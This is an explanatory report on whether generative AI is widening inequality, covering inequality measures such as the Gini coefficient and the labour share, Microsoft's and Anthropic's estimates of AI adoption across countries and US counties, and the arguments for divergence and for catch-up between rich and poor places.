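# Who uses generative AI, who gains from it, and whether it is widening inequality

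## What would it mean for AI to widen inequality?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material in response to requests, usually in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, was the first such product to reach a mass audience. Economists mostly expect the technology to make people more productive. They disagree about who will benefit, and part of that disagreement is about which people to compare.

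Some comparisons are between places, such as countries, regions or towns. People in rich countries use AI much more than people in poor ones, and if using it makes a country richer, that could widen the gap. Other comparisons are between workers, such as a programmer who now does twice as much work and a customer-service agent whose employer needs fewer agents. A third kind is between workers, who live on pay, and owners, whose companies, buildings and shares bring in profit or rent.

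These gaps can move in opposite directions. In a Manila call centre whose shareholders live in New York, for example, AI might help the weakest agents most, so that their results, and in time their pay, catch up with those of the best agents. But if the company keeps most of the extra revenue, its shareholders would get further ahead of all the agents. Whether the Philippines catches up with the United States would depend on how much of the money stays in Manila as wages. The claim that AI widens inequality can therefore be checked only if it specifies who is being compared and what is unequal between them.

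### Income, wealth and the labour share

Income is what a household receives over a period, such as wages, pensions, interest, dividends and benefits. Wealth is what it has at one moment. Wealth is usually measured as net worth, which Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, defines as everything a household owns (a home, savings, retirement accounts, stocks) minus everything it owes. A newly qualified surgeon with student loans may have a high income and negative wealth, while a retired couple who own their house outright may have a low income and substantial wealth. AI can affect either one. A pay rise adds to income, while a rise in a share price immediately adds to shareholders' wealth, even if they don't sell.

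Official income statistics are narrower than the everyday idea of income. The main American figures use "money income", which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* describes as income before tax, excluding in-kind transfers such as food assistance. The Bureau also leaves out capital gains, the profit from selling an asset for more than it cost. A boom in AI shares could therefore make some households much richer while barely changing the official measure of income inequality.

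Economists also split a whole country's income by its source. The labour share is the part that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest, mostly profit, interest and rent, is the capital share. For example, suppose a firm has 100 left after paying its suppliers, and it pays 60 in wages and keeps 40 as profit. AI then lets the same staff produce 5 more. If wages rise by 3 and profit by 2, the labour share stays at 60%. If the owners keep all 5, the labour share drops to 60 out of 105, or about 57%, even though nobody's pay has gone down.

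A shift in income from labour to capital would normally make households more unequal, because fewer people receive substantial income from capital than from work. WID.world's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026, describes capital income as even more concentrated than earnings from work. But some people are both workers and owners, such as employees whose pension funds hold shares, so a fall in the labour share is only indirect evidence about any particular household.

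### Using AI and being exposed to it

The adoption rate is the share of a population that used a generative AI product in a given period. Someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe in March counts the same as a lawyer who worked with it all month. The rate therefore leaves out intensity of use, which is how much adopters use AI and for what. A gap in adoption can close while a gap in intensity opens, if later adopters try AI only once or twice and early adopters rely on it throughout their working day.

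A job's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If a bookkeeper has ten equally large tasks and AI could help with six, the job's exposure is 60%, even if nobody in the office uses AI.

High exposure may help or hurt the bookkeeper. Automation means AI does a task in place of a person, such as reading invoices and entering them in the ledger. Augmentation means AI helps a person who still does the task, as when the bookkeeper asks a chatbot why two accounts don't balance and then fixes the error herself. The distinction is clearer for tasks than for jobs. A tool that only assists may still let a firm employ eight bookkeepers instead of ten, or it may make bookkeeping cheaper and bring in so many new clients that the firm hires two more.

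### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

We need a way to measure inequality before we can say it has risen. For example, five households might have yearly incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $100,000. We can line them up from poorest to richest and work out what share of their total income the poorest one has, then the poorest two together, and so on.

| Households, counting from the poorest | Share of households | Combined income | Share of all income |
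|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $10,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | $30,000 | 15% |
| 3 | 60% | $60,000 | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | $100,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | $200,000 | 100% |

The Lorenz curve plots the last column against the second, with the points joined by lines starting from zero. If all five households had the same income, it would be a straight diagonal, since 20% of households would have 20% of the income and 40% would have 40%. The more unequal the incomes, the further the curve falls below that diagonal.

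The Gini coefficient measures the sag as the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal, which is always 0.5. For these five households, the area under the curve is 0.3, so the area between the two lines is 0.2 and the Gini is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. A Gini of 0 means that everyone has the same, and a Gini of 1 means, in a large population, that one household has everything.

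If AI raises the richest household's income by a fifth, to $120,000, and leaves the others unchanged, the Gini rises from 0.40 to about 0.44. Inequality has widened, although no one is poorer. If AI instead raises all five incomes by 10%, the Gini stays at 0.40, even though the gap between top and bottom grows from $90,000 to $99,000. The Gini measures relative differences in income, so people who care about dollar gaps will want a different measure.

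The Gini can also stay the same while households' incomes change a lot. Four households on $20,000 and one on $120,000 have a Gini of 0.40, the same as the households in the table. Compared with the table, the poorest household has doubled its income, the richest has gained a fifth, one in the middle has lost a third, and another has lost half. Something similar, though much milder, has happened worldwide. Since 1980, according to WID.world, the income of the poorest half has grown by 1.8% a year, against 1.2% for the richest tenth. Income grew by more than 1.8% a year for the top 0.1% and by less than 1% for parts of the middle. Researchers therefore usually report the income shares of particular groups alongside the Gini, or the ratio between a high income and a low one.

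### From a gap in use to a gap in income

Much of the evidence on AI and inequality concerns who uses it. A gap in use can become a gap in income only if AI raises output, meaning that people produce more or better work for the same effort, and the gain reaches people as money. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot, or finishes a report early and goes home, may well be better off, but has produced no extra output. When output does rise, the gain can go into pay, into profit or, if competition forces firms to cut their prices, to customers, wherever they live.

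In a hypothetical example, two towns are identical except that 40% of workers use AI in Hightown and 20% do in Lowtown. Each user produces 5% more, so output rises by 2% in Hightown (40% of 5%) and 1% in Lowtown. If all the extra output goes into pay, average pay rises from 100 to 102 in Hightown and from 100 to 101 in Lowtown. Although adoption is twice as high in Hightown, the direct effect on the towns' relative pay is about one percentage point.

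A one-point gap in pay is close to the largest these assumptions allow. If half of the extra output goes into profit, the gap is half a point, and the profit goes to owners who may live in neither town. If prices fall instead, Lowtown's shoppers share some of the benefit of Hightown's productivity. Even if everyone in Hightown used AI and nobody in Lowtown did, the gap could not exceed the 5% that each user gains. The larger difference is within each town, where a user whose pay follows output ends up 5% ahead of a neighbour who does the same job without AI.

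The sum covers only the direct effect, and the indirect ones could be much bigger. One is learning. Suppose Hightown's users, with more experienced colleagues to copy, get to the point where AI adds 15% to their output, while Lowtown's users stay at 5%. Output is then up by 6% in one town and 1% in the other. People who know the tools well may also start new firms, which hire locally and draw in more such people. Job losses can do more damage than any difference in use: if Hightown's cheaper firms put a Lowtown employer out of business, and the 3% of Lowtown's workers who had jobs there find no others, the town's total pay falls by about 3%, which is three times the direct effect. (Learning can also work the other way, since Lowtown may be able to copy cheaply what Hightown found out by expensive trial and error.)

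Rising share prices can widen inequality even if everyone uses AI equally. When investors expect AI to bring a company profits for many years, they bid up its shares today. People who already own those shares gain the value of the expected profits at once, even if they have never used a chatbot.

### How unequal incomes and wealth already were

Income inequality in the United States was high long before ChatGPT. The Gini for household income rose from 0.397 in 1967 to 0.488 in 2022, according to *Income Gini Ratio for Households by Race of Householder, All Races*, an official series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data library. Nearly a quarter of that rise came in 1993, when the Census Bureau changed how it collected the data, so inequality probably rose less than these figures suggest. In 2024 the Gini was again 0.488. This is weak evidence that AI has not affected inequality,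 because the Gini reflects everything that affects incomes, and opposite effects could cancel out.

Whether inequality rises or falls can also depend on the measure, as it did in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The U.S. Census Bureau (2023) reported that income inequality before tax fell that year for the first time since 2007. It fell mainly because real incomes dropped in the middle and at the top, which is not how most people want inequality to fall. After tax, inequality at the bottom of the distribution rose, partly because pandemic payments and a larger Child Tax Credit had expired.

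*Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026) reports the Census Bureau's figures for 2025. The top fifth of households received 52.4% of all household income and the bottom fifth received 3%. A household at the 90th percentile, better off than nine in ten others, had about $261,300, or 13 times the $20,010 of a household at the 10th. The after-tax ratio was 10.01, the highest in the 17 years for which such figures exist, according to *Harmful 2025 Republican Reconciliation Law Left Millions of Children out* (2026), a post by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank. The one-point difference between Hightown and Lowtown looks small compared with these gaps. If income rose 1% for the household at the 90th percentile and stayed the same for the one at the 10th, the pre-tax ratio would rise from about 13.1 to 13.2.

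Wealth is far more unequal than income. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes quarterly estimates that start in 1989, and Beren reports the shares for the second quarter of 2026:

| Households, by wealth | Share of US household wealth |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% |

A Lorenz curve through these four groups implies a Gini of at least 0.75. The true value must be higher, because the calculation treats everyone within a group as equally rich, when the top 0.1% alone hold 15%. The bottom half had 3.5% in 1989 and less than 1% after the housing crash, so its share has been tiny for decades.

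The top 1%'s record share of wealth is partly a recent development. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), wealth inequality levelled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s, then rose again with three years of strong stock-market gains. In *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the Chicago economist Eric Zwick points out that the Federal Reserve counts whoever is at the top in a given quarter and does not follow the same households over time. The share held by the top 0.1% can therefore rise even while many households move in and out of the group.

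WID.world estimates that the richest tenth of adults worldwide receive 53% of income and own three-quarters of wealth, while the poorest half receive 8% and own 2%. Much of this inequality is between parts of the world. The average adult in North America and Oceania owns more than sixteen times as much as the average adult in Sub-Saharan Africa.

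## How much more is AI used in rich countries than in poor ones, and could that widen the gap between them?

Microsoft estimates that about 29% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 16% in the Global South (reported by the Thai news agency InfoQuest, 2026). The Global North means rich industrial countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea. The Global South means developing countries, including most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

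People in the North are therefore about 1.8 times as likely to use AI. But most users live in the South, because most people live there. Microsoft's worldwide average of 18.8% implies that the North has about a fifth of the world's population and the South has roughly two-thirds of all users.

AI use varies much more between individual countries than between the two groups. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 73.3% of working-age people using AI, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, while Thailand had 13.4%. The United States ranked 21st, with 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the same release.

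### How Microsoft estimates use

Few countries outside the rich world have good surveys of who uses AI, so Microsoft extrapolates from Windows computers. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, describes how the company calculates what it calls the AI User Share. The method multiplies the share of Microsoft's users who use AI by the share of the population with a computer or tablet, and then by a factor that accounts for phones.

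The first number comes from telemetry, the anonymised records that Windows sends to Microsoft unless the user opts out. The lab counts someone as an AI user if they visit any of 19 AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, even once, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded computer activity of any kind in a month.

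In some countries, including parts of Europe, most people opt out of sharing their data. For these countries, the lab combines the country's own figure with the world average. If people share data at half the usual rate, for example, the country's own figure gets half the weight. Because Europeans use AI more than the world average, this probably makes Europe's lead look smaller than it is.

The second number is less direct than its name suggests. The lab estimates how many computers and tablets a country has per working-age person, then rescales the result so that the country with the fewest counts as 10% and any country at or above the 90th percentile counts as 100%. Suppose the lowest country has 2 devices per 100 people and the 90th percentile is 82. A country with 20 devices per 100 people would then count as about 30%, and the lowest would count as 10%, five times its actual 2%. Without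 this floor, the estimates for the poorest countries would fall close to zero, which the lab considers unrealistic. Those estimates therefore rest partly on an assumption.

To estimate AI use on phones, the lab takes each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic and assumes that AI use divides in the same way. If 10% of people use AI on a computer and the ratio implies that 20% use it on a phone, the total is 28%. The lab subtracts two percentage points for people who do both, assuming that people who use AI on a phone are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a computer. They probably are more likely, so the total is a little too high, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge. In countries where most people go online by phone, most of the estimate depends on this step, and Microsoft has hardly any direct data on what people do on their phones.

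The data are thinnest for the poorest countries. Where Microsoft sees too little traffic, it gives every country in a region the same average. In the mid-2025 figures, Burundi, Eritrea and Ethiopia all have 6.37%, and Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, has the same 8.71% as Niger, Mali and Liberia. The series therefore can't show whether Niger is falling behind Nigeria. When Misra and colleagues divide use by the number of people online, Burundi comes out at 55%, ahead of Norway, because they are dividing a regional average by Burundi's tiny online population. Telemetry is also patchy in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China.

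Microsoft sells AI, and in its reports it urges governments to improve internet access and digital skills, which would bring it more customers. It has published its method and its results by country, so outsiders can check its calculations but not the telemetry behind them.

### Counting use instead of users

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes a different measure called the Anthropic AI Usage Index, or AUI (Anthropic, 2026). It is a country's share of all Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population. Denmark's AUI is 2.1, so its share of Claude use is about twice its share of the working-age population. India is among the five countries that use Claude most in total, but the AUI adjusts for its enormous population.

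The AUI depends on both the share of people who use Claude and how much they use it. It covers only Claude, which is particularly popular with programmers. About a third of conversations on its website and app in November 2025 involved computing or mathematical tasks. A country where millions of people use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on their phones, but few write software, could have a low AUI. Anthropic, like Microsoft, sells AI in the market it is measuring.

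A third way to measure AI use is through web traffic. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank study by Liu and Wang (2024), ranked countries by visits to ChatGPT's site per internet user. Misra and colleagues object that this leaves out the third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access. They also point out that Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis rank highest, probably because a few heavy users can move the figures in a small country. Misra and colleagues are defending a rival measure, but their objections seem fair.

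### How closely use follows national income

Microsoft's estimates of AI use tend to be higher in countries with higher GDP per head, the value of what a country produces in a year divided by its population. The Spearman correlation, which compares how countries rank on the two measures, is 0.83. A value of 1 would mean the rankings are identical, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

Part of this correlation comes from Microsoft's method, which multiplies the number of computers by other factors to estimate AI use, because richer countries have more computers per person. The Claude data are a useful check because Anthropic doesn't adjust for devices, and it also found that GDP per head accounts for much of the difference between countries.

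There are still large exceptions, as Microsoft's figures for mid-2025 show:

| Country | GDP per head | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | $87,925 | 45.3% |
| Denmark | $68,454 | 26.7% |
| Japan | $33,767 | 16.7% |
| Jordan | $4,456 | 25.4% |
| Bangladesh | $2,551 | 6.5% |
| India | $2,481 | 14.2% |

AI use was much higher in Jordan than in Japan, even though Jordan's income per head was less than a seventh of Japan's. India and Bangladesh are about equally poor, but Indians were more than twice as likely to use AI. Extra income seems to make less difference among rich countries. Excluding the Emirates and Singapore, most had usage rates between 25% and 45%.

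The rich countries in the table were rich long before ChatGPT, so the correlation doesn't show that AI made them rich. Money alone may not explain why people there use AI more, either. Richer countries also tend to have more schooling, more office jobs and more reliable electricity, and any of these could matter more.

### Is the gap widening?

Microsoft thinks the difference in AI use could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. It subtitled its report *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) "A Widening Digital Divide", and has repeated the claim since. The first three rows below are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last is from InfoQuest. The final column is the North's figure divided by the South's.

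| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown every time, while the ratio has barely changed. In the second half of 2025, adoption rose by 1.8 points in the North and 1.0 in the South, which Microsoft described as growing nearly twice as fast. Relative to their starting levels, however, the increases were 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South. In the second quarter of 2026, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, at about 5.2% against 4.7%. These differences in relative growth are too small to mean much, because the estimates depend on so many assumptions.

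Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI grew proportionally faster in Cambodia than in the Emirates, but the gap between the two countries still widened. Cambodia's share rose by about a quarter, but from only 4.6%, so it gained about one percentage point. The Emirates' share rose by less than a fifth, but it started much higher and gained almost eleven points.

We should expect the gap in percentage points to grow early on, even if the South eventually catches up completely. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. If the South followed the same path as the North a few years later, the gap would widen while the North was in its fast phase and shrink afterwards. Electricity is near the end of this process, with Microsoft putting access at 98.1% in the North and 88.9% in the South. Internet access is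 further behind, at 90.1% and 65.7%. The AI gap would have to nearly double to match today's internet gap of 24.4 points.

At its recent pace, the South is roughly three years behind the North. It gained about 3 percentage points in the year to mid-2026 and would need a little over two more years to reach 22.9%, the North's level in the first half of 2025. The delay matters most if early users gain something that latecomers can't easily get, such as customers or experience.

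The direct effect on income depends on the gap in percentage points. Suppose every user produces 5% more, as in Hightown and Lowtown. A gap of 9.8 points would then raise the North's output by about 0.5% relative to the South's, and a gap of 12.6 points would raise it by about 0.6%. Microsoft is right that the gap is widening by this measure, but the widening would have raised the North's relative output by only about a tenth of a percent.

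The effect is small even between countries with very different incomes. Norway's GDP per head is about 55 times Nigeria's. If everyone who used AI in mid-2025 produced 5% more, and Nigeria's rate of AI use is close to its regional average, Norway's GDP per head would have risen by 2.3% and Nigeria's by 0.4%. Norway's would then be about 56 times Nigeria's.

The ratio is a better guide to whether the South's share of AI users is catching up with its share of the world's people, and it has barely changed in Microsoft's series. The evidence from Claude is a little less reassuring. Anthropic found that gaps between countries were stable from August to November 2025, even as use evened out among American states. In later Claude data, however, the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use rose from 45% to 48%. This measure adds up use per head across countries, so a small country counts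 as much as a large one, and the share rises only if use per head grows faster in the leading countries than in the rest. The increase may be an early sign of a widening gap, or it may reflect changes in a few small countries or heavier use by programmers who were already Claude's heaviest users.

### Why people in poorer countries use AI less

Many people in the Global South aren't online. Dividing Microsoft's AI adoption rates for early 2026 by the share of people with internet access gives a rate of about 31% among internet users in the North and 23% in the South. Counting only internet users lowers the ratio between North and South from 1.8 to 1.3. If the South had the North's internet access, and the newly connected used AI as much as people already online, its adoption rate would have been about 21% instead of 15.4%, closing about half of the gap.

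Misra and colleagues argue that lack of internet access is the main obstacle in the least connected countries. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates, an average of 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries they studied. In Pakistan, about 10% of working-age people used AI, but a third of those online did.

However, this comparison favors these countries. When fewer than a third of people are online, as in Pakistan, those who are online are likely to be richer, better educated and more urban than the rest. In Norway, nearly everyone is online, including people with no interest in computers. It would be fairer to compare Pakistan's internet users with the best-educated third of Norwegians. Misra and colleagues accept that people who come online later may have weaker digital skills and take up AI more slowly. According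 to Microsoft, 70.1% of people in the North have basic digital skills, against 48.2% in the South, so internet access alone would probably close less than half of the gap in AI use.

Price probably affects how much people use AI more than whether they use it, because the main chatbots have free versions. A $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.3% of GDP per head in Norway and 15% in Nigeria. In Burundi, it's more than the entire GDP per head of $193. If the paid versions are much more capable, or allow much more use, two countries with the same adoption rate could get very different amounts of work out of AI.

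The best-known example of a cheap AI product spreading quickly is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that took off in January 2025 after the release of a new model. The share of working-age people in China using AI rose from 8% to 20% within months, which Misra and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek. The rise is better evidence about the effect of availability than about the effect of price, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and many people there may have been waiting for a good chatbot they could easily use, at any price.

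Language also affects how much people use AI. Chatbots learn from text, and far more of it is in English than in most other languages. Microsoft links the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better performance in Asian languages. Japan's adoption rate rose from 16.7% in mid-2025 to 24.7% a year later, and South Korea's from 25.9% to 40.6%. On a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, an OpenAI model from 2023 got 70% of the questions right in English and 50% in Japanese. A 2024 model got 89% and 80%, and on a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English.

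The timing fits, but new government policies also took effect in Japan in those months, and Microsoft does not separate the two. Japan and South Korea are also rich, so some of the biggest gains that Microsoft credits to language have so far widened the gap in points between the Global North and South. Similar gains could come later for speakers of Hausa or Khmer, though models have much less text to learn from in these languages, and some speakers can't read. Good speech recognition may help them more than a model's higher test score.

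Finally, the kind of work people do affects how much they use AI. A subsistence farmer has fewer uses for a chatbot than an accountant does, even with a fast connection and a free account. Programming is the clearest example, since it makes up so much of Claude's use and poor countries have few programmers. Better internet access wouldn't quickly change the jobs people do.

### What people in different countries use AI for

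Work is the most common use of Claude overall, but the mix varies with national income. Anthropic found that coursework takes up the largest share of use in the poorest countries, and personal matters the largest share in the richest. Its explanation is that the first people to adopt AI in a poor country tend to be students and technical workers with a specific need. As more people start using it, they ask everyday questions about recipes, holidays and health.

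This weakens the link between the gap in use and the gap in income. If much of the extra use in rich countries is personal, which adds little to output, the adoption rate exaggerates their advantage. Using AI for coursework in poor countries adds nothing to output this year, but it could add a good deal later if students learn more. If the chatbot simply writes the essay, students could learn less and produce less later. Anthropic's classification identifies conversations about coursework but doesn't measure how much the students learned.

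Anthropic suggests that better-educated countries could also get more out of AI at the same adoption rate, because it found that the education level of Claude's answers closely tracks that of users' questions. A trained engineer who asks a precise question gets a more expert answer than a beginner who asks a vague one, though a simpler answer may be exactly what the beginner needs.

### The case that AI will push countries apart

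*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), published by the International Monetary Fund, uses a model of the world economy to forecast how much different countries could gain from AI. A country's gain depends on how much of its economy is in sectors that AI can affect, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Rich countries do better on these measures, and in the model AI's boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than twice that in low-income ones. Better preparation and access would help poorer countries, but probably not enough to close the gap.

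The United Nations Development Programme also warns that AI could widen the gap between countries in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), which focuses on Asia and the Pacific. The title refers to the period when industrialisation put Western Europe and its offshoots far ahead of the rest of the world. A UN panel issued its own warning in July 2026, which the Irish Examiner reported in *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

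Suppose AI adds 4% to incomes in a rich country over ten years and 2% in a poor one. The poor country is better off than it would have been without AI, but the ratio between the two incomes rises by about 2%. At the growth rates since 1980 that WID.world reports, the incomes of the poorest half of the world's people gain about 6% on those of the richest tenth each decade. AI would cancel roughly a third of that, which would slow the convergence but not reverse it. If both gains from AI were five times as large, the gap would widen.

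Forecasts like this depend heavily on how prepared countries are for AI, which is hard to measure and can change. Current measures of preparedness are based on existing technology. If the next generation of AI works by voice, in local languages and on cheap phones, users will need fewer skills than the first users of ChatGPT did. But if the most valuable uses turn out to be large teams of AI agents working inside companies, those uses will require more computing power, better data and better managers, and poor countries will be further behind than adoption rates suggest.

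Trade could also widen the gap, by making some poor countries poorer. Several have grown by doing work for richer countries, such as answering calls, processing claims and writing routine code. If AI can do this work, a company in Chicago no longer needs to pay an office in Manila for it. Suppose these exports make up 8% of a country's GDP and it loses a quarter of them. Unless the workers found other jobs, the country would lose 2% of GDP. That is as much as the poor country gained from AI in the example above. The loss could happen even if no one in the country used AI, because it depends on whether the country's customers adopt it.

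Some of the gain may also leave the country as payments for the technology. If AI saves a Kenyan firm $100 and the firm pays $30 of that to an American supplier, Kenya is $70 better off. Competition between suppliers, and free models that anyone can run, would reduce the payment. A shortage of computing power would increase it.

### The case that poorer countries will catch up

The optimistic argument is that the average user in a poor country could gain much more from AI than the average user in a rich one, because poor countries have fewer experts. Rich countries already have plenty of doctors, engineers and agricultural advisers, so AI mostly saves them time. In a poor country, a nurse at a rural clinic without a doctor may get expert advice for the first time by asking an AI about an unusual rash.

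The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries can gain most from "small AI", meaning affordable tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. They don't have to build the most advanced models themselves, just as they didn't have to invent the mobile phone to benefit from it.

The North's adoption rate is 1.78 times the South's, so users in the South would have to gain 1.78 times as much for incomes in both to grow at the same rate. If users in the North produce 5% more, users in the South would need to produce about 9% more. That seems possible, especially if beginners gain more from AI than experts do, as they have in some workplaces. Keeping pace would be much harder for the poorest countries. Norway's adoption rate in mid-2025 was more than five times the estimate for Nigeria, so Nigerian users would have needed to gain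 about 26% to match a 5% gain among Norwegian users.

The calculation includes only AI's benefits to the people who use it, which makes it too pessimistic for some of the best cases. A nurse who uses AI may see thirty patients a day, and a farm adviser who uses it may visit hundreds of farms. If a health ministry uses AI to read chest X-rays, all the patients may benefit without being counted as users. A country's adoption rate could therefore stay low even while AI was doing a lot of good there.

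But clinics and farms often lack more than advice. The nurse may identify the disease but have no medicine for it, and a farmer who learns which fertiliser to buy may not be able to afford it. The World Bank itself lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions among the constraints. If these hold a clinic or a farm back, cheap expertise will raise output less than the shortage of experts suggests. We also don't yet have good economy-wide evidence that AI users in poor countries gain more than those in rich ones.

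Poor countries also have a smaller share of jobs exposed to AI, and people on both sides of the debate cite this. Suppose 60% of workers in a rich country and 20% in a poor one have desk jobs, and AI replaces one desk worker in twenty. The rich country loses 3% of its jobs and the poor one loses 1%. If AI instead makes every desk worker 10% more productive, and all workers produce about the same to begin with, output rises by 6% in the rich country and 2% in the poor one. Having few exposed jobs therefore helps a poor country catch up only if AI does more harm than good in those jobs. Even then, the protection is incomplete, because in many poor countries the exposed jobs are among the best paid and are the ones educated young people hope to get.

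## Inside a country, is AI use concentrated in affluent cities?

*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 32.9% of working-age people in America's metropolitan counties used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in rural counties. This gap of 16.7 percentage points is wider than the 12.1-point gap between the Global North and the Global South in the same quarter. Both the US and international figures come from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab.

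"Rural" here covers only counties where fewer than 5,000 people live in towns. Counties with larger towns but no metropolitan area form a middle group, which Misra and colleagues call micropolitan, and 21.8% of people there used AI. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) gives the national average as 31.3%, which implies that only 10% to 14% of working-age Americans live outside metropolitan counties. If all of them used AI at the metropolitan rate, the national average would rise by only 1.6 percentage points.

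The uneven spread of AI use within the United States can't explain much of why the country ranks only 21st in the world, though Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* gives it as part of the reason. Even America's metropolitan areas are far behind Ireland, France and Norway, where, IT之家 reports, close to half of working-age people use AI.

The gap could still matter for rural areas themselves. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says that if nobody addresses it, it is "one more factor that will exacerbate the opportunity gap" in America (Axios, *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines*, 2026). The direct effect on output would be modest. If each user produces 5% more, as in Hightown and Lowtown, a 16.7-point gap in use raises metropolitan output by about 0.8% relative to rural output.

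### How Microsoft estimates AI use in a county

Microsoft has plenty of data for Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, but almost none for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 residents. In a place that small, a few people's habits could double or halve the measured rate of AI use. Misra and colleagues therefore use a small-area model, which combines a county's own data with a prediction based on other places.

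The county's own figure is the share of its regular Microsoft users who use AI. The prediction depends on the neighboring counties, the county's state, its residents' ages and whether it is metropolitan, micropolitan or rural. The more Microsoft users a county has, the more weight its own figure gets. For example, if 30% of the users in a small county use AI, the prediction is 16%, and the county's own figure gets a quarter of the weight, then the estimate is 19.5%.

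The prediction is a sum:

logit(share using AI) = national baseline + age and urbanicity + state + neighbours + noise

The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It lets Misra and colleagues add up several influences without predicting a share below 0% or above 100%. For example, a share of 30% has a logit of about −0.85. If being rural lowered the logit by 0.8, to −1.65, the predicted share would be 16%. The researchers estimate the size of each influence from all the counties together.

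They then make three adjustments. For 268 of the 3,143 counties, mostly small ones where the data looked unreliable, they substitute a simpler prediction based on age and state. They scale every county's estimate to account for access to broadband, computers and smartphones, since most of the telemetry comes from desktops and laptops. Finally, they multiply all the estimates by the same number so that the average matches Microsoft's national figure.

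Part of the link between AI use and demographics therefore comes from the estimation method. Harding County's estimate is low partly because other rural counties have low rates, so it can't count as further evidence that rural people use AI less. Even if its residents were unusually keen on AI, the estimate would hardly change. The rural effect itself comes from counties with real data, but the method may make small counties look more typical of their kind than they are.

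The adjustment for devices could matter more, because it affects large counties too. Poor and rural households are less likely to have broadband or a computer, so the adjustment tends to lower the estimates for poor and rural places. This is reasonable, since people without a connection can't use a chatbot, but it means income affects the estimates indirectly, even though Misra and colleagues didn't include income in the model.

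Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *America's new AI map shows something surprising*, that a big urban-rural gap remains after controlling for age and income. But we would expect some gap to remain whatever the true level of AI use in the smallest counties, because the estimates for those counties depend on whether they are labelled rural.

Misra and colleagues did test the model. They removed one state at a time and predicted AI use in its counties from the patterns of age and urbanicity in the rest of the country. In 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 regular Microsoft users each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates and missed them by 2 percentage points on average. The full estimates for such large counties depend mostly on their own data, so this is good evidence that age and urbanicity really do go with AI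 use. (The correlation is somewhat flattering, because both sets of numbers went through the same adjustment for devices.)

Using data from neighbouring areas helped less consistently. It made predictions 10% to 18% more accurate in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but didn't help in Texas or New York. These tests couldn't detect an error common to all of Microsoft's data, because nobody has an independent survey of AI use in every county.

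### College towns

The places with the highest estimated AI use are mostly college towns. Williamsburg, Virginia, home of the College of William and Mary, leads with 73.2%, followed by Harrisonburg, Virginia, home of James Madison University, with 67.5%. According to Route Fifty, all of the top 15 counties with at least 10,000 residents have a college or university. Lichtenberg reports that Microsoft's researchers noticed this by chance, when one of them recognised the names on a list of the top 20 counties.

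Microsoft also reports that AI use averages 28.6% in counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 and 20.3% in other counties. Both numbers are below the national average of 31.3%, so they must be averages across counties, not weighted by population. A county of 5,000 people counts as much as Los Angeles. The comparison helps show what kind of county uses AI, but it gives small places far more influence than they have in the economy.

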